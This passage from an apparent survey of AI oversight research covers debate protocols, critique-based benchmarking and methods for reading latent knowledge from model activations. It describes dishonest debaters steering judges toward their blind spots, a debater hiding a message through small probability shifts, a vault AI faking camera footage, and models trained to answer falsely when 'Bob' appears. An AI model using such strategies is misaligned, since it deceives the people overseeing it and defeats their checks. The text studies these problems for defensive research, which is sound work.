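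The argument for debate assumes that the judge gets the last step right. A judge who errs on 1% of small points would be reliable if the points came up at random, but the debaters choose them. If a dishonest system learns which 1% the judge gets wrong, it can try to steer every debate toward those points.

### Flaws that neither side can find

An honest system with limited computing power can lose a debate even when the judge is infallible. One hypothetical example is a debate in 1900 about Cole's number, 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, when mathematicians knew that it wasn't prime but didn't know its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and argues that otherwise it would have a factor below its square root, which is about 12.15 billion. The debater then divides the numbers up to 12.2 billion into 122 ranges of 100 million and claims that each range contains no factor.

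Exactly one of these claims is false, because the smaller factor, 193,707,721, lies in the second range. The honest opponent knows that some claim is false but not which one. Under the original rules, the opponent has to choose one claim to attack, and a guess has a 1 in 122 chance of being right. The dishonest debater may not know where the factor is either, and doesn't need to. A modern computer finds these factors almost instantly, but for suitably chosen 600-digit numbers, no known method could find the factors in a reasonable time on today's machines.

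Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The original question was easy, since a quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but the dishonest debater replaced it with hard questions. They note that this also happened in earlier debate experiments that Barnes reported in 2020, though no one had designed a debater to do it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem in 2024 by requiring the first debater to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. An honest debater can then win with limited computing power. For the program, the first debater would have to write documentation that explains how and why every piece of the code works and answers every plausible objection in advance. Debate then loses much of its appeal, because the debaters can no longer go straight to the one point in dispute.

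### Prover–estimator debate

The newer method brings back the narrowing but gives the two systems different jobs. A *prover* breaks its argument into smaller claims, and an *estimator* gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that claim until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge.

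In the debate about Cole's number, the estimator no longer has to guess where the factor is. It can give each claim a probability of 121/122, or about 99.2%, to indicate that one of them is false but it doesn't know which. The prover gains nothing by arguing that one of these probabilities is too high, since that would undermine its own argument. It gains very little by arguing that one is too low, because even a claim that is certainly true is only 0.8 percentage points above the estimate. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins and the false argument fails.

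For this to work, the estimator needs only probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find such probabilities with not much more computing power than the prover. Their construction repeatedly plays the prover against itself, so it requires a prover whose strategy is already fixed.

A true argument of the same form would also fail, because the protocol can't distinguish it from the false one. For a number of similar size that is prime, all 122 claims are true, but a dishonest estimator could still assign each a probability of 99.2%. The prover could then show only that each figure is 0.8 points too low.

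To rule out such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the individual claims must not have a large effect on whether the original claim is true. A test for primes from the 1970s allows a stable argument. It picks a random number and uses it in a quick calculation on the number being tested. A prime always passes, while a number that isn't prime passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices. A prover could therefore claim that the number passes with each of 100 random choices. If it is prime, all 100 claims are true, and otherwise about 25 or fewer are. For a prime, lowering every probability by one percentage point reduces the expected number of true claims only from 100 to 99. To defeat this argument, a dishonest estimator would have to lower many probabilities far more, and the prover could then pick one and show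 that it was badly wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument made of solvable parts can beat any estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is unstable. So instability can prevent the judge from reaching a correct answer but shouldn't lead the judge to accept a wrong one. The prover needs to find only one stable argument, even if many unstable ones exist. The main results apply to questions for which a correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", would have a proof that someone could check in a limited time with the help of human judgement.

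An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one claim given others), which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the present authors found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each claim on its own.

Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. A conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence has a good chance of having one, because a single piece can be weaker than it looked without changing the result. An argument that depends on every one of 1,000 steps is unlikely to be stable, because an estimator can give each step a 99.9% chance of being true and one step will still be false on average. Mathematical proofs often have this form, though a proof assistant can check them instead. No such tool exists for long chains of reasoning about history or policy, but a judge should probably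 be suspicious of those anyway.

### A correct verdict can hide other influence

A debater may be able to win honestly and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins. But many true arguments support that conclusion, and the debater can choose the ones that suggest the damage came from neglected maintenance. The opponent has no reason to object to that suggestion if the debate is only about whether the bridge is safe.

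Holland and colleagues study this in a theoretical model based on the 2024 protocol. At each step, one debater reports a probability, and the other can challenge it if it looks inaccurate. The first debater shifts every report slightly, in a direction that depends on the hidden message. Each shift is too small to justify a challenge, so it hardly affects the debater's chance of winning. But over many rounds the shifts add up, and the debate record can reveal a good deal about a matter that was never in dispute.

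As a partial remedy, they let the opponent challenge a persistent drift over many rounds as well as a single bad report. This requires more checking by the judge and addresses only the strategy they studied. The result is mathematical and doesn't show how often real systems use that strategy. Still, the behavior in the bridge example is familiar from human advocacy. An evaluator who uses debate should treat the verdict as evidence about the question asked, and be wary of anything else they seem to learn from the transcript.

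### Missing information and missing skill

Most of the encouraging experiments on debate withhold information from the judge. In the first, Irving, Christiano and Amodei used an image classifier as the judge and had it identify handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels in support of different digits. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% without a debate to 88.9% with one, and with four pixels, from 48.2% to 85.2%.

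Khan and colleagues did something similar with language in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story but could see which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges scored 76% and 48%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. This would be expected if the truth is easier to defend, and it contrasts with the danger, described earlier, that a single persuasive system misleads its judge.

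A lot of the benefit here comes from quotations, which help much less when the judge lacks skill. Someone who doesn't know calculus gains little from seeing a disputed line of a proof, because they still have to decide whether it follows from the one before.

Kenton and colleagues tested this difference in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). They kept the reading tasks and added mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. In the added tasks, the judge had the same material as the debaters but was a weaker model. On the reading tasks, judges who saw a debate did better than judges who answered alone. On the added tasks, the results were mixed, and stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy less than Khan and colleagues had found.

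Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Debate did better on every task when the researchers randomly assigned the answer the consultant had to defend. Random assignment puts consultancy at a disadvantage, because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusts it is right only half the time. The researchers therefore also let the models choose their own answers. Judges were still less likely to accept a wrong answer after a debate than after a consultation.

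The 2026 study of human and AI judges mentioned earlier had a similar result, with debate helping only the humans. When an opponent points out a flaw, it helps only if the judge recognises it as one, and people may have been better at this than the models that stood in for them. Even so, the humans were only 57.6% accurate after a debate, which is too low to rely on for anything important.

An evaluator can measure how much of the gap between the judge and the debaters comes from missing information by giving the judge the document. Suppose a judge is right 50% of the time alone and 85% after reading the document, while the debaters are right 95% of the time. Missing information accounts for 35 points of the gap and missing skill for the other 10. If a debate raises the judge who hasn't read the document to 80%, it is a fairly good substitute for reading. Only a score above 85% would show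 that debate also made up for some of the missing skill, which is what an evaluator needs when the system understands the subject better than everyone else. Many published successes don't show whether debate made up for missing skill or only for missing information, because the experiments report no score for a judge with the document and enough time to read it.

### Ranking systems by the errors others can find

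A debate produces a verdict on one answer, whereas Marro and colleagues use criticism to rank whole systems without an answer key. They compare their method, *critique-resilient benchmarking*, to a court because an answer counts as correct unless a challenger has shown that it is wrong.

Each system writes a question and submits it with its own answer, and every other system looks for flaws in either. If a judge upholds even one complaint, the question is discarded. Marro and colleagues call this step the feasibility gate. It is meant to stop a system from winning by asking questions that have no answer or that it can't answer itself.

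The other systems then try the remaining questions, and each question's author accepts or criticises their answers. A criticism must include a *witness of error*, such as a counterexample, a faulty line of algebra or two contradictory statements. The judge can check a witness by looking at a small part of the answer. The author can also complain that an answer is too obscure to check, so a system that solves a problem but skips the crucial steps can lose the point. The ranking therefore partly measures how clearly a system explains itself.

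If the system that wrote the question criticises another system's answer, the two may debate the criticism for up to five turns each. The other systems then vote on it, and if they don't all agree, a person decides. If the question turns out to be badly posed, neither system gets the point.

Marro and colleagues turn the results into ratings with a formula much like the Elo formula for chess. A system with answering strength $\beta$ succeeds on a question of difficulty $\theta$ with probability

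$$\Pr(\text{answerer wins}) = \sigma(\beta - \theta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The difficulty $\theta$ is the sum of the author's strength at setting hard questions and a correction for the individual question. If the author's strength is 0.5 and the correction is 0.3, then $\theta = 0.8$. A system with $\beta = 2$ succeeds on this question with probability $\sigma(1.2) \approx 0.77$, and one with $\beta = -1$ with probability $\sigma(-1.8) \approx 0.14$. A system with $\beta = \theta$ succeeds half the time. Only the differences between $\beta$ and $\theta$ matter, so the researchers set the average $\beta$ to zero. They then choose the strengths and difficulties that best explain all the results, so nobody has to say in advance how hard a question is.

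The method was tried on eight language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, with up to five attempts to get it through the gate. The other seven models attempted every question, which made 2,464 pairings of a question with an answerer. Of these, 1,897 involved a valid question and counted towards the ratings. The model answering the question won 1,226 of them, and the model that wrote it won 671.

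| Model | Place in the ranking of answerers | Questions that passed the gate, out of 44 | Score on a 2025 mathematics competition (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | Top group | 44 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Top group | 44 | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Top group | 44 | 94.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Top group | 44 | 89.2% |
| Phi-4 | Middle group | 15 | 20.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Middle group | 35 | 16.7% |
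| GPT-4o | Middle group | 37 | 7.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Last | 8 | 5.8% |

Ratings based on some of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the results on the rest, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common result. The ratings also had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' scores in three mathematics competitions. But four of the eight models are very strong and the other four are much weaker. A ranking that separated these two groups correctly but ordered the models randomly within each would have an average correlation of 0.76 with the true order. So the experiment shows that the method can tell strong models from weak ones, but provides much less evidence that it can rank the best models against each other, which is what an evaluator will want it to do.

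People could also have answered many of the questions. Claude's published sample asks for the singular points and genus of a particular curve, which a graduate student in the right field could work out. This was sensible, because the researchers needed some way to check the results, but it means that this experiment, like earlier ones, was practice for the case where no available judge understands the concept as well as the AI does.

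### How weak the judge can be

The method saves a lot of human work. In the main experiment, human judges ruled on only 61 complaints. Including trial runs, they ruled on 186 in about 90 hours. The judges all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science. To test whether much weaker judges could have done the job, Marro and colleagues replaced them with each of the eight models in turn. The ranking hardly changed, with correlations between 0.98 and 1.

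In a separate check, Marro and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to provide the reference answers. By this standard, GPT-3.5 had answered only about 16% of the questions correctly, but 95% of its verdicts on criticisms matched GPT-5.4's. The researchers conclude that finding errors is much easier than avoiding them.

That may well be true of mathematics, but these figures support it less than they appear to, because almost all the criticisms in the experiment were sound. Question writers criticised 618 answers, and only about 25 of those criticisms failed. A judge who upheld every criticism without reading it would have changed about 25 of the 1,897 results, which would barely affect the ratings. To learn whether weak judges can resist false criticism, researchers would have to supply much more of it, preferably from systems trained to make it convincing.

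One example suggests that GPT-3.5 would struggle as a judge. A model's answer confused two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical object, and the model admitted the mistake during the debate. The other judges upheld the criticism. GPT-3.5 wrote that the criticism was valid but voted against it, apparently because the model had admitted the mistake. Since the vote wasn't unanimous, a person had to decide.

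### Why surviving criticism is not proof

If a critic demonstrates an error and the demonstration is confirmed, the answer is wrong. If no critic does, the answer may be right, or the critics may have missed a flaw. How much to trust an answer that survives criticism therefore depends on how good the critics are.

Suppose critics review 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. They never succeed against a right answer, and they find a flaw in 150 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the 850 answers that survive, 94% are right. With harder questions, suppose only 400 of 1,000 answers are right and the critics again find flaws in 150 wrong ones. Again 850 answers survive, but only 47% of them are right. An evaluator without an answer key would see 150 rejected answers and 850 survivors in both cases.

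The ratings also can't distinguish an easy question from an error that the question's author missed, because the answer survives in both cases. Marro and colleagues first considered scoring each system separately on writing questions and finding errors. An easy question should lower the author's writing score, and a missed error should lower its error-finding score. Since they couldn't tell which score to lower, they combined the two skills into one. A system with a low score may therefore write easy questions, or write hard ones and fail to notice when others get them wrong.

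Contradictions between the surviving answers to a question can reveal missed errors. Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare these answers and found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or about 4%. The rate was 14% to 18% in pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% when both answers came from the four strongest models. The researchers take this as a sign that fewer errors will survive as models improve.

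But this only checks consistency, so it can't detect an error that both answers share. As earlier sections described, the strongest models make many of the same mistakes. If all the critics share a system's misconception, they will pass its wrong answers, and those answers will agree with one another. Worse, they may attack a correct answer from a system that doesn't share the misconception. The judge then has to recognise that the attack is mistaken, which may require understanding that the judge lacks. Including critics with different training would help, even if they are weaker, since a critic needs to find only one flaw.

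Marro and colleagues acknowledge that their standard of correctness depends on the critics, the judge and the time available. They point out one advantage of this, which is that when better critics become available, evaluators can run them on the same questions and revise the ratings without writing a new test. A statement such as "these answers survived four critics for an hour each" is also more informative than "these answers are correct", as long as people remember what it means.

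The method needs a subject in which wrong answers usually contain a small, checkable error, as they mostly do in mathematics and programming. A critic of an essay on the fall of Rome could point to causes the essay neglects, but the judge would have to know a great deal about Rome to decide whether the omissions matter. Judges can also fail to confirm a real error when it is visible only in the answer as a whole.

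### Exams that the system writes itself

A system that can write hard questions for other systems could also write them for people. According to one proposal, a system can prove that it is superhuman by setting an exam that no human expert can pass, even with search engines and other software, but that experts can mark once they see the answers. The experts wouldn't need to understand how the system found the answers.

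The proposal is too easy to satisfy as it stands. Any laptop can choose two 300-digit prime numbers, multiply them, and ask for the factors of the result. No expert could answer, but anyone with suitable software could quickly check the factors. The laptop succeeds because it started from the answer. The obvious fix is to give the exam to a separate copy of the system that hasn't seen the original's notes and has a fixed amount of time. A copy of the laptop would do no better than the experts. Marro and colleagues' gate doesn't require this, since it only checks whether the answer from the system that wrote the question survives criticism. A system could therefore get credit for writing questions that it couldn't solve without starting from the answers.

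Even with the repair, passing such an exam may show very little understanding. A sufficiently large quantum computer could factor numbers that no person or ordinary computer can, and people could check its answers by multiplying, but nobody would conclude that it understood number theory. To support a broader claim, the exam has to cover many kinds of question, and someone other than the system should choose the topics, as Marro and colleagues did when they assigned the 44 areas of mathematics. The evaluator also has to count every question the system submitted, including those it failed, and give the human experts a comparable chance.

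An exam that met these conditions would be good evidence that the system can solve certain problems better than people can. To show how much better, the systems would have to sit each other's exams. The larger restriction is that experts must be able to mark the answers, which limits the exam to problems where finding an answer is much harder than checking it. A system that understood the fall of Rome better than any historian couldn't show it this way, because historians couldn't reliably mark the exam.

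## Reading what a model represents as true

Historians who can't judge a system's account of the fall of Rome might still be able to find out whether the system represents that account as true. A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its answer from them. If the activations contain information that the answer leaves out, researchers may be able to read it directly.

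*Latent knowledge* is what a model internally represents as true, whether or not its output reflects it. For example, if training on radiologists' approval has led the scan-reading program to label scans with faint tumours as clear, its activations might still differ between those scans and healthy ones. Reading the program's latent knowledge could reveal a tumour that no radiologist can see, but if the program wrongly represents a healthy patient as having cancer, even a perfect reading will reproduce that error.

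### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage people would approve of. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge only the footage. The best-looking footage might come from a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or feeds the camera a false picture.

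The predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict the footage correctly in that case, so the information that people lack is somewhere in its activations. If people could get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?", they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

One way to get an answer is to attach a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions. People train it on simple cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and they can see everything that happens. They hope it will then answer correctly in complicated cases too. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

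A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* takes the predicted footage and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Label from a person who sees the footage |
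|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it while the camera shows a false picture | No | Yes | Yes |

If people label only cases like the first two, both reporters match every label, so the labels don't determine which reporter training produces. Adding cases like the third makes training favor the human simulator, because only the human simulator matches the wrong labels in those cases.

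People could instead set up harder cases whose answers they know. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera. An operator stages a theft using the ninth and labels the result, while an observer checks for only three others and sees nothing wrong. The operator's label exposes a reporter that imitates this observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks all 100. That second reporter will still fail if the vault exploits a fact of physics that nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people more science, but a reporter could then imitate the best-informed of them.

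Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But the more the predictor's representation of the world differs from human concepts, the more complicated the translator has to be, while the simulator stays the same size. Penalising long computations faces a similar objection, though Christiano and colleagues think a clever choice of training cases might overcome it.

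"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks a strategy that works in the worst case, so it rejects any strategy for which it can describe one coherent situation where the strategy fails. Its argument therefore doesn't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator, and it considers it plausible at first sight that such training would produce a translator. But an evaluator couldn't tell from a reporter's training score whether it was a translator or a human simulator.

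### Contrast-consistent search

If human labels can't separate the two reporters, researchers might use a method that doesn't need labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which looks for a feature of the activations that follows the same logical rules as truth.

The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". For each question, researchers write one statement that answers "Yes", $x^+$, and one that answers "No", $x^-$. They run a language model on both and record its activations. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". They then train a *probe*, a small formula that takes a weighted sum of the activations and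 converts it into a probability $p(x)$ that the statement is true. Training chooses the weights that make this quantity as small as possible, on average over all the pairs:

$$\left(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right)^2 + \min\left(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe confidently calls at least one of them false. Suppose the probe gives "Cats are mammals" a probability of 0.95 and its negation 0.03. The loss is

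$$(0.95 - 0.97)^2 + 0.03^2 = 0.0004 + 0.0009 = 0.0013.$$

If the probe is undecided and gives both 0.5, the loss is

$$(0.5 - 0.5)^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.25.$$

A probe could score perfectly on the first term alone by answering 0.5 to everything, and on the second term alone by calling every statement false.

Swapping the probabilities in the confident pair, so that "Cats are mammals" gets 0.03, also gives a loss of 0.0013. CCS can therefore divide statements into two groups but can't determine which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried labeling the groups both ways and kept the more accurate labeling, which requires an answer key. A few easy questions might be enough to decide which group is true.

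Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the CCS probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one option. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question, to tempt the model into giving another wrong answer. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS applied to its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model kept latent knowledge of the right answer even when it gave a false one, though they note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. They didn't test any model that was actively lying.

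### Features that behave like truth

Truth is not the only feature that satisfies the CCS loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. Let $h$ be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if not, and suppose a probe gives $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The loss is

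$$\left(h - (1 - (1 - h))\right)^2 + \min(h,\, 1-h)^2 = 0,$$

although the probe says nothing about which answers are true. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a weighted sum of activations could express it.

Experiments showed that a probe can learn a different feature from the one researchers are looking for. Farquhar and colleagues gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews and used probes to look for a feature that indicated whether each review was positive. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes had learned to detect which word was there, as had principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction in which the activations vary most.

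In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned that Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the word for her opinion matched the last word of the statement. A third experiment didn't state her opinion, but included examples in which she gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new questions about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would have given, while they did well on other topics.

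These results resemble the human simulator problem. A language model learns to predict text written by people with many different opinions, so representing what various groups believe probably helps it. Because those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, adding more rules of logic is unlikely to exclude them. Checks on a system's outputs have the same weakness.

CCS and PCA also agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would, although PCA doesn't use the rule about negation. CCS seems to mostly find whatever differs most prominently between the two statements in a pair. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features by grouping similar pairs and adjusting each group's activations separately. This can help with some distractions, but the most prominent remaining feature may still not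 be truth.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

A later method asks the model itself for labels and doesn't examine its activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a *pretrained* model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training on human ratings. Their algorithm, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. It gives a labelled set $D$ the score

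$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

The sum measures *mutual predictability*, or how confidently the model can predict each label $y_i$ for statement $x_i$ from all the others. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. The score must penalize contradictions because labeling every statement "true" would make the labels easy to predict.

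Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests.

The first two can't both be true, and neither can the last two. Suppose the labels are false, true, false, true, and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three. The sum is then $4 \ln 0.9 \approx -0.42$. If the labels instead favour both honesty and cheating, no single concept explains them, and the model might give each one a probability of only 0.5, making the sum $4 \ln 0.5 \approx -2.77$. Reversing all four original labels would also be coherent, but the model gives that pattern a lower probability because it has learned what "harmless" means, whereas CCS has no such way to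 tell true from false.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long. ICM therefore starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It chooses the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from a poor early choice.

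The table compares models that learned from ICM's labels with models that learned from labels supplied by people or a reference source.

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer to a question that invites misconceptions true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which chatbot reply is better? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
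| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not reported |

The supplied labels for the chatbot replies were judgements by individual people. The labels for the other tasks were reference answers, so on those tasks ICM did almost as well as training with an answer key.

The blog task is the most relevant to a capability gap, because the model was much better at it than people. Five annotators identified the male author 60% of the time on a sample of the test. When they labelled examples for the model to learn from, only 53.8% of their labels were right, and those labels failed to bring out the model's full ability. ICM brought it out without their labels, which the researchers could confirm because the bloggers had stated their own gender.

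Wen and colleagues then used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons and trained an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 with those labels. On average, it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. However, the model that scored both assistants was itself a product of Anthropic's normal training. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an announcement of the method, had reported that an assistant based on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

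ICM can't find a concept unless it is already prominent in the model. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked ICM to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the question indicated that the sun mattered. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of such methods, in which the most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description in terms of what the pretrained model has already learned. Choosing that set makes sense when the truth is simple for the model to describe, but a widespread human misconception can have a short description too.

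### Stress tests

ICM's results looked so good that the researchers repeated the experiments to check that they hadn't accidentally trained on the correct labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) later found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that much simpler methods did nearly as well. They gave pretrained models a few examples with random labels, which show the kind of task but not how to do it. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between having no examples and having many correct ones. Using the model's own predictions as examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

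These methods worked because the models could already do the tasks and needed little elicitation. When the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by around ten points, while the unsupervised methods they tested mostly gained nothing or got worse. They didn't test ICM at this size.

They also found that the misconceptions test gave away some of its answers. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, with proposed answers including London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. ICM's consistency rule for this test required all four to have the same label, because the answer key marks them all as false. A model that knows only that London is a capital can then reject Saint Petersburg too. The 90.9% in the table therefore comes partly from the answer key.

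Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM itself. When they ran the published code on the chatbot replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. Only someone with an answer key would have known to stop it at the peak.

An overlapping team then built tests closer to the conditions an evaluator might face. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used two Llama 3.1 models to test CCS, PCA, repeated prompting, and probes trained on easier questions. It didn't include ICM, which takes a lot of compute to run, but repeated prompting works in a similar way.

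Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when a prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem. Most lost less than five points when the prompt had extra punctuation, and less than two when the tense changed, so the loss seems to depend on how prominent the distraction is. Another test used statements labelled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. When the researchers asked which statements were correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

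The methods also failed to identify questions with no factual answer. Some distinguished right from wrong maths solutions well, but assigned about as much confidence to political value judgements as to the maths. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but no method was reliable across all the tests. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because these methods are most useful where there is no answer key to reveal them.

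### Models trained to give wrong answers

To test whether a probe can read knowledge that a model doesn't output, researchers need a model that gives false answers to questions it can answer correctly. Mallen and colleagues created such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) by training language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes only on prompts without "Bob" and tested them on prompts with "Bob".

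They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the model's answers to prompts without Bob and its answers to prompts with him. For example, if the model's answers scored 0.95 without Bob and 0.35 with him, the probe would score about 0.88 on the prompts with Bob. On questions harder than those in its training set, the probe recovered 75%. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the experiment on recurrent networks, which process text differently from most language models.

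This is good evidence that a model's activations can contain a correct answer while its output is wrong. It is weaker evidence that a probe can avoid becoming a human simulator, because the researchers knew the right answers. A probe that predicted what a well-informed person would say could have passed the test as well as one that tracked the truth. To tell the two apart, researchers would need questions on which well-informed people are wrong and the model is right.

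The artificial errors may also be unusually easy to get around. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on a narrow subject strongly biases its activations, and that simple tools can reveal the subject. A model that has learned to give "Bob" answers may keep most of its earlier knowledge and change only how it uses that knowledge. A model that gradually comes to mislead people over long and varied training might not keep the correct answer in a form that is so easy to recover.

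A more recent test, by Canavan and colleagues in 2026, required probes to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, as they might be for an evaluator with very few known attacks, none of the methods that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained only on statements comparing the sizes of numbers scored 0.87 on the larger Llama model, but the same kind of probe scored only 0.67 on the smaller one. An evaluator without labelled attacks could not have known which result to expect.

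### Concepts with no human counterpart

Researchers who use a probe for cancer assume that the program represents cancer, or at least something that people can translate into that concept. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of finding such a translation *ontology identification*. An ontology is the set of concepts a person or system uses to describe the world, and an *ontology mismatch* occurs when the system's concepts differ from human ones.

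Some mismatches are easy to resolve. A predictor that records what is at each point in space may not separately record whether the diamond is in the vault, but a short calculation can determine this. The calculation is longer if the predictor works with atoms, and longer still if it works with the fields that physicists use to describe them. A system could also predict social trends from principles that don't refer to any individual's beliefs, and people might struggle to translate those principles into statements about a particular person. Christiano and colleagues worry most about systems whose internal calculations are too messy to resemble any concept a person would recognise.

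A probe will still produce an answer in such cases. Suppose the scan-reading program sorts tissue into 30 patterns that have no medical names. Researchers train a probe on scans with confirmed diagnoses, which contain only 12 of the patterns. The probe learns which of those 12 usually accompany cancer. When a scan contains one of the other 18, the probability it gives depends on how its formula happens to extend to that pattern. A high probability could mean that the program has detected a tumour, or only that the new pattern resembles an old one in some unimportant way.

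Activations can still provide evidence without a translation. If the program consistently represents two groups of scans differently, and no radiologist can tell the groups apart, the program is drawing a distinction they can't, even if it gives the same answer for both groups. Following the patients could show whether the distinction predicts something real, although nobody could yet say what the distinction is.

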